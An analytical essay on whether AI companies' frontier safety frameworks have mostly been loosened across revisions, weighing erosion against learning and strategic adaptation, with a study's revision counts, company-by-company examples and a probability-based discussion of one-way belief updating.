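# When safety commitments are only ever loosened: erosion or learning?

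## What is being revised, and what counts as loosening?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI company states when it will treat a model as too dangerous to train or release, and what it will do in that case. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The names vary (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework), but most of the companies worry about the same few things: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up the development of more AI.

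The companies began this voluntarily. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that no standardised external audit exists. Few outsiders have tried to assess whether companies keep the commitments in their frameworks.

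Companies expect to revise these documents. METR found an update clause in all twelve. OpenAI calls its framework a "living document", and Microsoft expects that better science may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones. The Emirati company G42 promises to define a more advanced threshold, with stronger safeguards, once a model reaches the current one. Magic, which builds coding models, writes that it may move its threshold "upward" as evidence of safety comes in, which would let models become more capable before they trigger it. So a revision is not in itself a broken promise, and Magic announced even a possible loosening in advance.

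### How an if-then commitment works

The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise, called an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the company will hold the model back until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

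The example concerns a model's ability to coach someone through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The model reaches the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", if it could give that person a better than one-in-ten chance of success. Nobody can test for this directly, because the experiment would involve making the weapon. Testers therefore set easier tasks, such as biology questions, and argue that a model that fails those could not manage the harder one. The company can also set its trigger below the dangerous level of ability, as a buffer.

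If a model sets off the trigger, the company may release it only in a form from which a determined user cannot extract the advice. The company must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it should neither release nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as the warning signs appear.

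Such commitments have changed what developers do. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold. They applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

### Four places to revise it

An invented commitment makes it easier to see where the text can move. Call the company Tarn, and suppose that it publishes this:

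> Before each release, an outside laboratory will put 200 questions about handling dangerous viruses to a version of the model without refusal training. If that version answers more than 60 per cent correctly, we will not release the model until expert testers have spent 300 hours trying and failing to get weapons advice out of it. If our safeguards cannot pass this test, we will stop training larger models. We support a law that would hold every developer to the same rule.

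Tarn now has a model that scores 70 per cent. Under the rule as written, the model waits.

Tarn could change the threshold. At 80 per cent instead of 60, the model goes out with no further testing.

The laboratory could leave the threshold alone and change the evaluation criteria, which cover how, when and by whom the test is run. Suppose it now tests the ordinary version of the model, refusal training included. The model declines half the questions and scores 35 per cent, below the unchanged threshold of 60, so the laboratory releases it. This is a serious worry in practice, because a model that looks harmless in testing may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Carnegie Endowment therefore stresses that testers have to make a real effort to get the best performance out of the model.

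The third place a commitment can be loosened is the deployment bar, the set of conditions a model must meet before release. Tarn might replace the 300 hours of failed attacks with "adequate safeguards". It could then release a model that everyone agrees has crossed the threshold, as long as somebody at Tarn considers the model's filter adequate. The promise to stop training larger models could be loosened in the same way.

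A company can also revise its stance on regulation. If Tarn drops its last sentence, or keeps it and lobbies for a weaker law, the model with 70 per cent still waits, but Tarn has removed something that might have stopped it from editing the other three sentences next year. Karnofsky thinks nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that early commitments are partly meant to try out rules that governments can later enforce. A company often takes its stance on regulation in letters, testimony and draft bills outside the framework, so a reader who compares two versions of the framework can miss the change.

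### Loosening, tightening and the awkward cases

A change to a commitment's scope, trigger, wording or consequence is a loosening if the commitment then binds its maker less, and a tightening if it binds its maker more. Both terms describe how strictly a commitment binds its maker, not how dangerous the model is. If Tarn's virus questions turn out to be answerable by any biology undergraduate, a higher threshold loosens the commitment but may not make anyone less safe.

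*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks line by line. A change counts if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. The paper ranks the strength of an obligation by its wording. "Must", "will" and plain statements of practice ("we test every model") are the strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations.

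Most changes are easy to classify with rules like these. Some are not, and any count of loosenings depends on how those are classified.

In an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, a safety case, the structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable, "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards). In the later version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The engineers may well keep updating them, but the framework no longer requires it, and Zhu counts the change as a loosening because "may" is a weaker obligation than "will". Such wording is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached even to decisions about pausing development.

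A revision can also replace a number with a vaguer description. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates", and the revised one has progress accelerating substantially "from historical rates". The revision removed the fixed baseline as well as the 2x figure. Removing the figure alone might not count, since it was only an example and Zhu's rules ignore changes to examples unless the rule changes with them. Another edit to the same sentence arguably did more. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so it could apply to a capable model before anyone had used it that way, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" to do so.

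Dropping a numerical threshold does not always weaken a commitment much, though. Until June 2026, xAI's conditions for deployment included a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on the MASK benchmark. It then switched to a general judgement about whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu also codes this as a loosening. But a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would have met the old condition, so it is hard to be confident that the new one demands less, although it is certainly harder to check.

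Sometimes a commitment moves to another document. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to plan audits of its security, with independent validation and experienced outside attackers. Version 3.0 omits this promise, though a companion document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, has a more general statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Zhu classes this as a relocation and counts relocations as loosenings. That seems fair here, since the new wording is less specific. It would be less fair if a company moved a promise word for word into a document with legal force, which might bind the company more. Much depends on how easily the company can change the second document and whether readers can track the changes. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the Frontier Compliance Framework from the site that hosted them.

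The hardest revisions to classify drop one duty and add another. Meta's old rule for a model at its "high" risk level was "Do not release". The new rule is "Deploy with mitigations", but Meta now also requires strong additional evidence that the mitigations withstand attack and bring the risk down to moderate. Zhu codes any such mixed change as a loosening. This convention is clear, but it biases the count toward loosening, and a coder with the opposite convention would find more tightenings in the same documents.

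Zhu puts wholly new duties in a separate class, "added", although by the definition above a new duty is a tightening, since the company now owes something it did not owe before. Counting changes also does not show how much each one matters. If a company abandons a promise to pause and takes on ten small reporting duties, the count is one loosening and ten tightenings.

### Three explanations

If a change is plainly a loosening, the next question is why the company made it. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and noted that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening when a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons. There are three explanations to compare.

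Learning means revising a rule because evidence shows the company set it badly. Karnofsky expected a lot of this, and warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards of the time might look ill-conceived after a year or two.

Strategic adaptation means openly changing a rule because circumstances, such as rivals' conduct, have altered its advantages or drawbacks, even if the company has learned nothing new about the danger. Karnofsky gave advance notice of this too, suggesting that early commitments could contain "escape clauses" allowing a company to stop complying if a non-complying rival is close to building more capable models.

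Erosion is the weakening of a rule under pressure from interests, without evidence that would justify it. Revenue is the obvious interest, but avoiding fines is another. Under SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a strict promise now exposes it to fines that a vague one largely avoids. A company that weakens its promises for that reason and says so is adapting, but if it attributes the change to better science that it does not have, the rule has eroded.

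Safety commitments can erode without anyone lying, because people can engage in motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people are more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach, but only to the extent that they can construct seemingly reasonable justifications for them. The psychologist Dan Kahan explains in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that the "motive" is a goal that biases people's judgement without their knowing it.

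Tarn's staff might see the score of 70 per cent as bad news, comb through the test and report the real faults they find. Nobody would have looked for those faults if the model had scored 50. A liar would know that the threshold was sound and claim otherwise, and leaked emails might expose the lie. Leaked emails from Tarn's staff would contain no such evidence, because the staff sincerely believe their report.

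More than one of these explanations can apply to a single change. Suppose the faults in Tarn's test justify raising the threshold from 60 to 70 per cent, but Tarn raises it to 80 after a rival releases a comparable model. The first ten points are learning. The other ten are strategic adaptation if Tarn gives the rival's release as its reason, and erosion if it attributes the whole increase to the faults in the test.

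An outsider rarely has the information to divide up a change like that, but can usually see which way the rule moved and, after several revisions, whether it keeps moving the same way. Suppose Tarn revises its framework ten times and loosens it nine times. Learning could produce this run if Tarn began deliberately strict because it knew very little, and strategic adaptation could produce it if Tarn openly responded to steady pressure from rivals. It is still natural to suspect erosion, because we expect honest mistakes to be both too strict and too lax, and so expect honest corrections to go both ways. How strongly the direction of the run alone favours erosion depends on how many times more probable nine loosenings in ten are under erosion than under learning, or under strategic adaptation. Statisticians call that figure a likelihood ratio, and if it is close to one, the run is almost no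 evidence of why Tarn changed its rules.

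## Have AI companies' safety frameworks mostly been loosened?

Companies have loosened most of the commitments they changed, but they have also added many new ones. In September 2026 Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75 per cent) were loosenings. The companies also added 173 commitments with no counterpart in the earlier version. If all of these count as tightenings, loosenings make up about 48 per cent of all changes.

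The study started with every public version of the frameworks of all twelve companies that have one. Five of them (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia) had published only one version, so the result covers the other seven. For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the older text, looked for the passage in the newer text that served the same purpose, and then searched the newer text for commitments that had no equivalent in the older one. This produced 710 entries. In the table, "loosened" includes commitments that a company removed or moved to another document. The last column shows the share of loosenings when additions count as tightenings.

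| Company and revision | Loosened | Tightened | Added | Loosened, % of changes to existing commitments | Loosened, % of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (Oct 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82 | 59 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (Feb 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93 | 65 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (Apr 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94 | 71 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (Sep 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71 | 53 |
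| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (Apr 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38 | 22 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (Apr 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46 | 14 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (Feb 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69 | 43 |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (Jul 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 73 | 46 |
| xAI, first to second draft (Feb 2025) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| xAI, Feb to Aug 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | 63 | 50 |
| xAI, Aug to Dec 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 25 | 11 |
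| xAI, Dec 2025 to Jun 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71 | 55 |
| All twelve | 230 | 77 | 173 | 75 | 48 |

In nine of the twelve revisions, the company loosened more existing commitments than it tightened. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's April 2026 update, Meta's rewrite that same month, and an xAI revision that changed only four existing commitments. One of the nine hardly counts, because xAI changed only one commitment between two drafts ten days apart.

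The share of loosenings stayed between 67 and 78 per cent when Zhu left out each company in turn, so no single company accounts for the result. The lowest figure comes from leaving out Anthropic, whose two revisions contain 103 of the 230 loosenings. The share has also changed little over time, from 78 per cent for revisions before 2026 to 72 per cent for those since.

The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting each revision separately. The companies loosened about 43 per cent of these, left another 43 per cent unchanged and tightened about 14 per cent.

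### How far the 75 per cent depends on the counting rules

The result depends most on how additions are treated. Leaving them out makes the record look more one-sided than it is. When they are included, loosenings are a majority in only six of the twelve revisions. But a third of the additions come from Meta's 2026 rewrite, and without Meta the overall share of loosenings would be 55 per cent even with additions counted as tightenings. Zhu warns that the count of additions for Naver, a South Korean company, is too high because only a summary page of its 2024 framework is still public.

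The 75 per cent figure is more useful for judging whether companies stand by what they promised, because a new duty to report incidents does not make up for a dropped promise to let outsiders test a model. Neither figure is much help in judging whether the frameworks now demand less overall, because both count a small change the same as a large one.

Counting the 54 mixed changes as loosenings also raises the figure. If they are left out, the share of loosenings is 70 per cent. If they are counted as tightenings, it is about 58 per cent, and if additions are also counted as tightenings, it is about 37 per cent. That last figure is the most generous to the companies, and probably too generous, since it means counting Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" as a pure tightening.

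Some of the imbalance may also come from Zhu's scale for the strength of an obligation. A commitment that begins "we will" is already at the top, so a later edit to the verb can only weaken it. A company can still tighten such a commitment in other ways, such as by lowering a threshold or covering more models.

The count also excludes seven of the nineteen revisions in the collection. Five are Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every change. Zhu mainly wanted to measure how much companies omit from their own accounts of a revision, and a redline omits nothing. The other two are early updates by Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zhu separately traced one of the redlined revisions, Anthropic's 3.0 to 3.1, and found four loosenings, one addition and 56 unchanged commitments. Including it would barely change the total, but the other six could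 shift it in either direction.

A model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding on all 710 entries. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after re-reading 45 of them and changing one. Three fresh runs of the model agreed closely on the direction of change, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhu then re-examined the 249 entries on which at least one run disagreed with the existing codes. On a sample of fifty entries, the share of loosenings was 78 and 77 per cent when coded by two other Claude models, compared with 85 per cent under Zhu's final codes.

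The direction of the result is the same across coders, though the exact size is not. But every coder apart from Zhu was a Claude model working from rules that Zhu wrote. Their agreement is evidence that the rules are clear enough to apply consistently, but weaker evidence about whether a lawyer or a safety engineer would count the same changes as loosenings. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework has one of the highest shares of loosenings in the table, which is some evidence that the Claude models did not favor Anthropic.

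The tightenings in the table add up to 77, which makes 307 changes to existing commitments, but Zhu's text gives 306. The extra one is in Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025, for which Zhu lists seven tightenings in one place and gives a total that implies six in another. The share of changes that loosened commitments rounds to 75 per cent either way.

### OpenAI's revision of 2025

Counts like these don't show what the companies changed. OpenAI's only full revision is the most lopsided of the larger revisions, and the changes counted as loosenings in it differ widely from one another.

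OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) scored models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. Testers scored each model before and after safeguards. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and could keep developing only those that scored high or below. OpenAI (2025) restated both rules in a February update on its voluntary commitments.

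OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced these rules two months later, allows the company to release a model with "High" capability once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether they do, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI said it dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. This explanation is odd for "medium", which had marked the deployment bar in February, though OpenAI may have meant that the High threshold was the one that mattered in practice.

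Another of OpenAI's reasons is better. Under the Beta, OpenAI repeated its capability tests on the safeguarded model to get the second score. It now calls that approach "flawed" and says it will assess each safeguard separately. It does not explain the flaw, but an obvious candidate is that a model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons will score low on a weapons test even if a persistent user could talk it into answering. If that was the problem, this part of the revision looks like learning. A dangerous model could have met the old standard, although outsiders could check that standard more easily than the new one.

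Version 2 loosened the capability threshold for biological and chemical weapons but tightened the one for cyberattacks. In the Beta, a model that enabled "anyone" to create a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat was at the Critical level, so OpenAI could not develop it further unless safeguards brought the score down. In version 2, a model that helps people with only basic training make known biological or chemical weapons is at the High level, which requires safeguards before release but does not halt development. The Critical level now covers models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats, and models that can carry out the whole production process themselves. For cyberattacks, the Critical level used to require a model that could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical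 systems", so a less capable model would now reach it.

OpenAI also dropped persuasion as a tracked risk, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage). It said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Stelling and colleagues point out that the Beta had also promised a dedicated effort to find kinds of risk that nobody had yet listed. They found no company that still made more than a token commitment to do this.

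The most disputed addition is a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

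This is strategic adaptation written into the rules in advance. OpenAI argues that safeguards achieve less once another developer offers the same dangerous ability without them; it does not claim to have learned that they are unnecessary. The conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the one about overall risk, and "more protective than the other developer" is a low bar if the other developer has almost no protection. There may also be an easier route. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", and that part of the text does not include the duty to make a public announcement.

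A second disputed change is in a footnote, where OpenAI writes that models it makes by distilling, fine-tuning or quantising a model below the High threshold will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe they have become significantly more capable. Distilling means training a new model to imitate another one, fine-tuning means training a model further on selected data, and quantising means storing its numbers less precisely to save memory. The exemption makes good sense for quantising, which tends to make a model slightly worse, but less sense for fine-tuning, which OpenAI listed in the Beta as a way to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. The exception for significant increases helps only if someone has reason to suspect such an increase before running the tests.

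OpenAI's change log lists the clause about rivals but omits the footnote and a change to outside testing. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to new models. Under version 2, it will work with outside testers "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. Zhu counts the footnote and the testing change as silent changes.

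### Lost numbers and dropped tests

Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision removed both the "2x" example and the fixed 2020–2024 baseline from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Removing the baseline may matter more. Suppose that progress becomes 1.5 times faster over a few years, and then 1.5 times faster again. It is then 2.25 times as fast as in 2020–2024, which is past the old example figure, but it has never been more than 1.5 times as fast as in the years just before. Without a fixed baseline, Google DeepMind can choose the comparison after it has seen the result. Dropping a figure that nobody knows how to measure well is defensible, but the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened", which is hard to reconcile with this change.

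Stelling and colleagues compared the same two versions and lowered several of their scores for Google DeepMind. The old framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the new one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The new version also replaces a list of what the company would monitor after release with the phrase "post-market monitoring". A new provision lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when it decides on deployment.

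These findings do not independently confirm Zhu's, because Zhu used several of the same changes as examples to guide the coding. Stelling and colleagues also allow that some of the edits may reflect learning, or may have changed only the public text and not what the engineers do.

xAI was the other company whose framework Stelling and colleagues followed from one version to the next. Its February 2025 framework promised that outside experts would test its safeguards by trying to defeat them. The researchers found that xAI had dropped this promise by August. Instead, it wrote that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, which would let them read about the safeguards but not test them. An earlier commitment to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became "we may notify".

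In xAI's defence, the February text was labelled a draft, and people expect drafts to change. The August version also tightened ten commitments. But xAI published no explanation for this revision or for the three others in Zhu's count. xAI's changes could be learning, adaptation or erosion, and the text alone gives no reason to favour one over the others.

Microsoft gave a reason for one of its loosenings. It had promised to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 changed this to at least every twelve. In its change log, it said it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", presumably the European code of practice, which calls for a yearly assessment. Microsoft thus relaxed a voluntary promise to match a less strict legal minimum, and nothing in its explanation suggests that it had found six-monthly reviews useless.

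Under its older framework, Naver aimed to evaluate systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. Version 2.0 replaced this with separate criteria for a system's context, use and impact. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework likewise dropped a trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective computing power, and xAI gave up its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty. Some of these figures were arbitrary, and a company might learn that they triggered tests at the wrong moments. But outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a number, which they cannot do with a general judgement about impact.

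Meta's record is the most mixed. Its 2026 rewrite tightened slightly more commitments than it loosened and added 57 new ones. A year earlier, Meta had replaced the text of version 1.1 without changing the version number. Among other edits, it deleted the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covers, so models that only equalled the best existing ones were no longer included. Zhu records this change but leaves it out of the main count.

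### The pause commitments

The July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, from the campaigning nonprofit Future of Life Institute, focuses on the most important promises. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to danger. According to its summary, reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and argue that it has "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

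The full report supports this more narrowly than the summary suggests. Seven experts graded the companies, but only one made the remark about undermining frameworks, and it was only about Anthropic, which had replaced its unilateral pause commitment with a conditional one. The report also attributes the criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to a single expert. The other experts may well agree, but readers cannot tell because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

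The charge also needs qualifying for OpenAI. Version 2 still requires the company to halt development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The clause about rivals does cover Critical systems, so a careless competitor could in principle lower the standard for adequate safeguards, which weakens the requirement to pause but doesn't remove it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the panellists, goes further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Future of Life Institute published his comment with the index. OpenAI's text does not support his claim, since it still bars the release of a High model whose safeguards are inadequate.

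The same panel gave these four companies the best marks for their frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta. The other five scored lower, mostly because they had not published a framework. A company that never promised to pause cannot break that promise, so a list of retreats can only include companies that made commitments.

None of the four answered the charge in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Axios' report on the index. The only company reply in the article came from the French developer Mistral, which received the lowest grade. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave customers to add their own safety controls. That objection has no bearing on whether other companies weakened their pledges. Axios also noted that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic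 risks from AI, and that several of the panellists share its concerns.

### What companies say about their own changes

A reader who relied on the companies' own accounts would have missed much of this. Zhu checked 392 changes, including additions, against the companies' published change logs and announcements, excluding xAI, which published none. In 64 per cent of cases, the companies did not disclose both that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, they omitted the change entirely. In the rest, they mentioned the type of commitment but not how it had changed, as when Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" its reviews.

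By this measure, companies failed to identify 70 per cent of their loosenings (130 of 187) and 52 per cent of their tightenings (28 of 54). For example, Google DeepMind identified eight of the ten tightenings in its April 2026 update but none of the six loosenings.

However, the gap nearly disappears if only complete omissions count, since companies left out 33 per cent of loosenings and 30 per cent of tightenings. They mention the subject of a change about as often for loosenings as for tightenings, but are vaguer about what they did when loosening. This finding is weaker than the headline figures suggest, and it depends on the distinction between clear and vague announcements, on which Zhu's coders agreed least.

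The statistics also need caution. Zhu calculates that a gap as large as the one between 70 and 52 per cent would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But the calculation treats every change as independent, even though changes in the same revision share a change log and probably the same few writers. Elsewhere in the study, Zhu gives less weight to this kind of test for that reason. The gap runs the same way in seven of the eight revisions, which is more reassuring, though one of those seven includes only two tightenings and three others only four each.

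Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for why change logs leave out some changes. The first is that the people who write a log may describe the revision by theme, as they understood it, and overlook changes to individual promises. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found something similar at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where specialised teams could not see how their separate deviations added up. But such oversights should affect tightenings as often as loosenings. The second explanation is that organisations may show outsiders stricter rules than the ones they follow, in which case they would report loosenings less often than tightenings. Zhu thinks the figures fit this explanation better, but does not infer deliberate concealment, since the writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

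The wording of the logs is not enough to tell whether a change loosened a commitment. For example, OpenAI introduced the clause about rivals as an effort to "clarify our focus on marginal risk". Someone playing down a loosening might write "clarify", but so might someone who sincerely believed that the company had always meant its promise to depend on what rivals did.

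## Would honest learning send revisions in both directions?

Honest learning does not necessarily send revisions in both directions. A theorem of probability supports the expectation that it will, but the theorem limits the average size of the corrections, not the number in each direction. A company that learns honestly can easily loosen a rule five times in a row, provided it is ready to tighten the rule sharply when something goes wrong.

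The theorem applies to the beliefs of a rational person who is about to see some evidence. She can list the beliefs she might hold afterwards and judge how probable each one is. The average of those beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the belief she holds now. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and Yudkowsky (2007) calls it "conservation of expected evidence".

The proof is short. Let H be the hypothesis that a model is dangerous, and let E be the event that it fails a safety test. P(H) is the probability of H, and P(H | E) is the probability of H once the model has failed. The model either fails or passes, so

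P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals P(H | E) × P(E), and the same goes for "not E". Therefore

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs she might end up with. Subtracting P(H) from both sides gives a statement about revisions:

P(E) × [P(H | E) − P(H)] + P(not E) × [P(H | not E) − P(H)] = 0.

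Each square bracket contains one possible revision. If the test is informative, one revision is upward and the other is downward, and they sum to zero when weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose Tarn, the invented company with the virus test, expects next year's evidence to show, on average, that its threshold of 60 per cent is too strict. It has a reason to raise the threshold now. If it instead waits and raises the threshold every year by about as much as an outsider would have predicted, something other than new evidence is probably driving the changes.

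### What happens when economists test forecasters

Economists use the same theorem to check whether forecasters make good use of what they know. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, studied successive forecasts of the same event, covering the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Such forecasts resemble a company's repeated revisions of one rule. If a forecaster has used all the information available in January, her January revision should not help predict her April revision. In 50 of his 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so one upward revision tended to be followed by another.

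One-way runs are therefore common even among people with no obvious stake in which way a figure moves. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already examined about 1,200 adjustments that major forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters took in news slowly, and their behaviour was consistent with a dislike of large, rapid changes. A forecaster like that who learns that a figure is ten points too low might raise it in five steps of two points. A safety team could loosen a threshold it knows to be too strict in the same gradual way, which would be a fault in its reasoning but not erosion.

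Groups may be especially likely to under-react. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically over-react to their own news, while the average of their forecasts under-reacts. If a framework is a compromise among many people, its revisions may under-react too.

Slow, one-way revision may not be a fault. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) point out in *Learning About the Long Run* that the standard tests assume forecasters know how the economy works and lack only the latest data. They simulated forecasters who follow the rules of probability perfectly but have to learn how interest rates behave. In 1951, these forecasters think rates are unlikely to move far from their usual level and stay there. This was reasonable because the United States had been on a gold or silver standard almost continuously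 since its founding. Interest rates then rose enormously and fell again over several decades.

The simulated forecasters made the same kinds of predictable errors that economists find in real forecasts, and kept making them for decades. Forecasters who started out believing that interest rates were steadier than they really were erred in the opposite direction from those who started out believing that rates wandered more than they did. The pattern disappeared only when the initial beliefs happened to be centred on the truth.

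This is compatible with the theorem because its average uses the learner's own probabilities. Someone who looks back knowing the right answer can often see that every revision was bound to go in the same direction, but the learner could not have seen this at the time. Farmer and colleagues add that learning is quick where the same pattern repeats, as with the seasons, and can be extremely slow where it does not. Dangerous AI incidents have so far been rare enough to belong with the slow cases.

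Revisions can also go back and forth too much. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2021) compares how much a person's beliefs move with how much she learns. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in belief. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), where p is the belief, so it is greatest at 50 per cent and zero at complete certainty. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

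Someone about to watch two coin tosses believes there is a 25 per cent chance that both will be heads. If the first is heads and the second tails, her belief goes from 25 to 50 to 0 per cent, a movement of about 0.31, although her uncertainty falls by only 0.19. If both are tails, the movement is just 0.06. The average movement over all four possible sequences is 0.19, the same as the fall in uncertainty.

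Augenblick and Rabin applied this to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20 per cent more than they should have, given how much uncertainty they resolved. It would be hard to say a company was learning if it loosened its framework one year, tightened it the next and loosened it again without becoming any surer of where the danger lay, even though its revisions might look even-handed.

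### When a rational person can predict the direction

*Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) explains that a rational person can sometimes predict which way she will change her mind, contrary to the popular version of the theorem. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election, and you are about to open a newspaper that will settle it. You should be 99 per cent sure that your confidence will rise. But it will rise by only one point if the candidate won and fall by 99 points if the candidate lost, so the average change is zero.

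Carlsmith was writing about people, himself included, who grew more worried about AI every time an impressive new model came out, even though they had expected such models. He thinks this is often a mistake, because if you know the next model will alarm you, and you trust your future judgement, you should be alarmed already.

He also says you should never think it more than 50 per cent likely that your belief in something will later double, or more than 10 per cent likely that it will grow tenfold. This follows from the same averaging rule as before. If a belief of 5 per cent had a 60 per cent chance of reaching 10 per cent, that possibility alone would contribute 6 points to the average, which is already more than 5. Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent in 2021 and more than doubled the figure soon afterwards. He accepts that he may have received enough worrying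 evidence to justify the increase, but he suspects that the first figure was wrong.

Carlsmith thinks people should generally expect evidence to move them towards whatever they already believe is true. This helps the companies' case, because a developer that sincerely believes its models are probably safe should expect its tests to confirm this, and so should expect to relax its commitments.

But he gives an example that works the other way. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10 per cent. You can predict that you will become more worried, even though you think you will probably survive. A company that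 expects to build far more capable models, and cannot tell in advance whether they will be safe, is in much the same position, so its worry should rise as it gets closer to building them.

### Five quiet years

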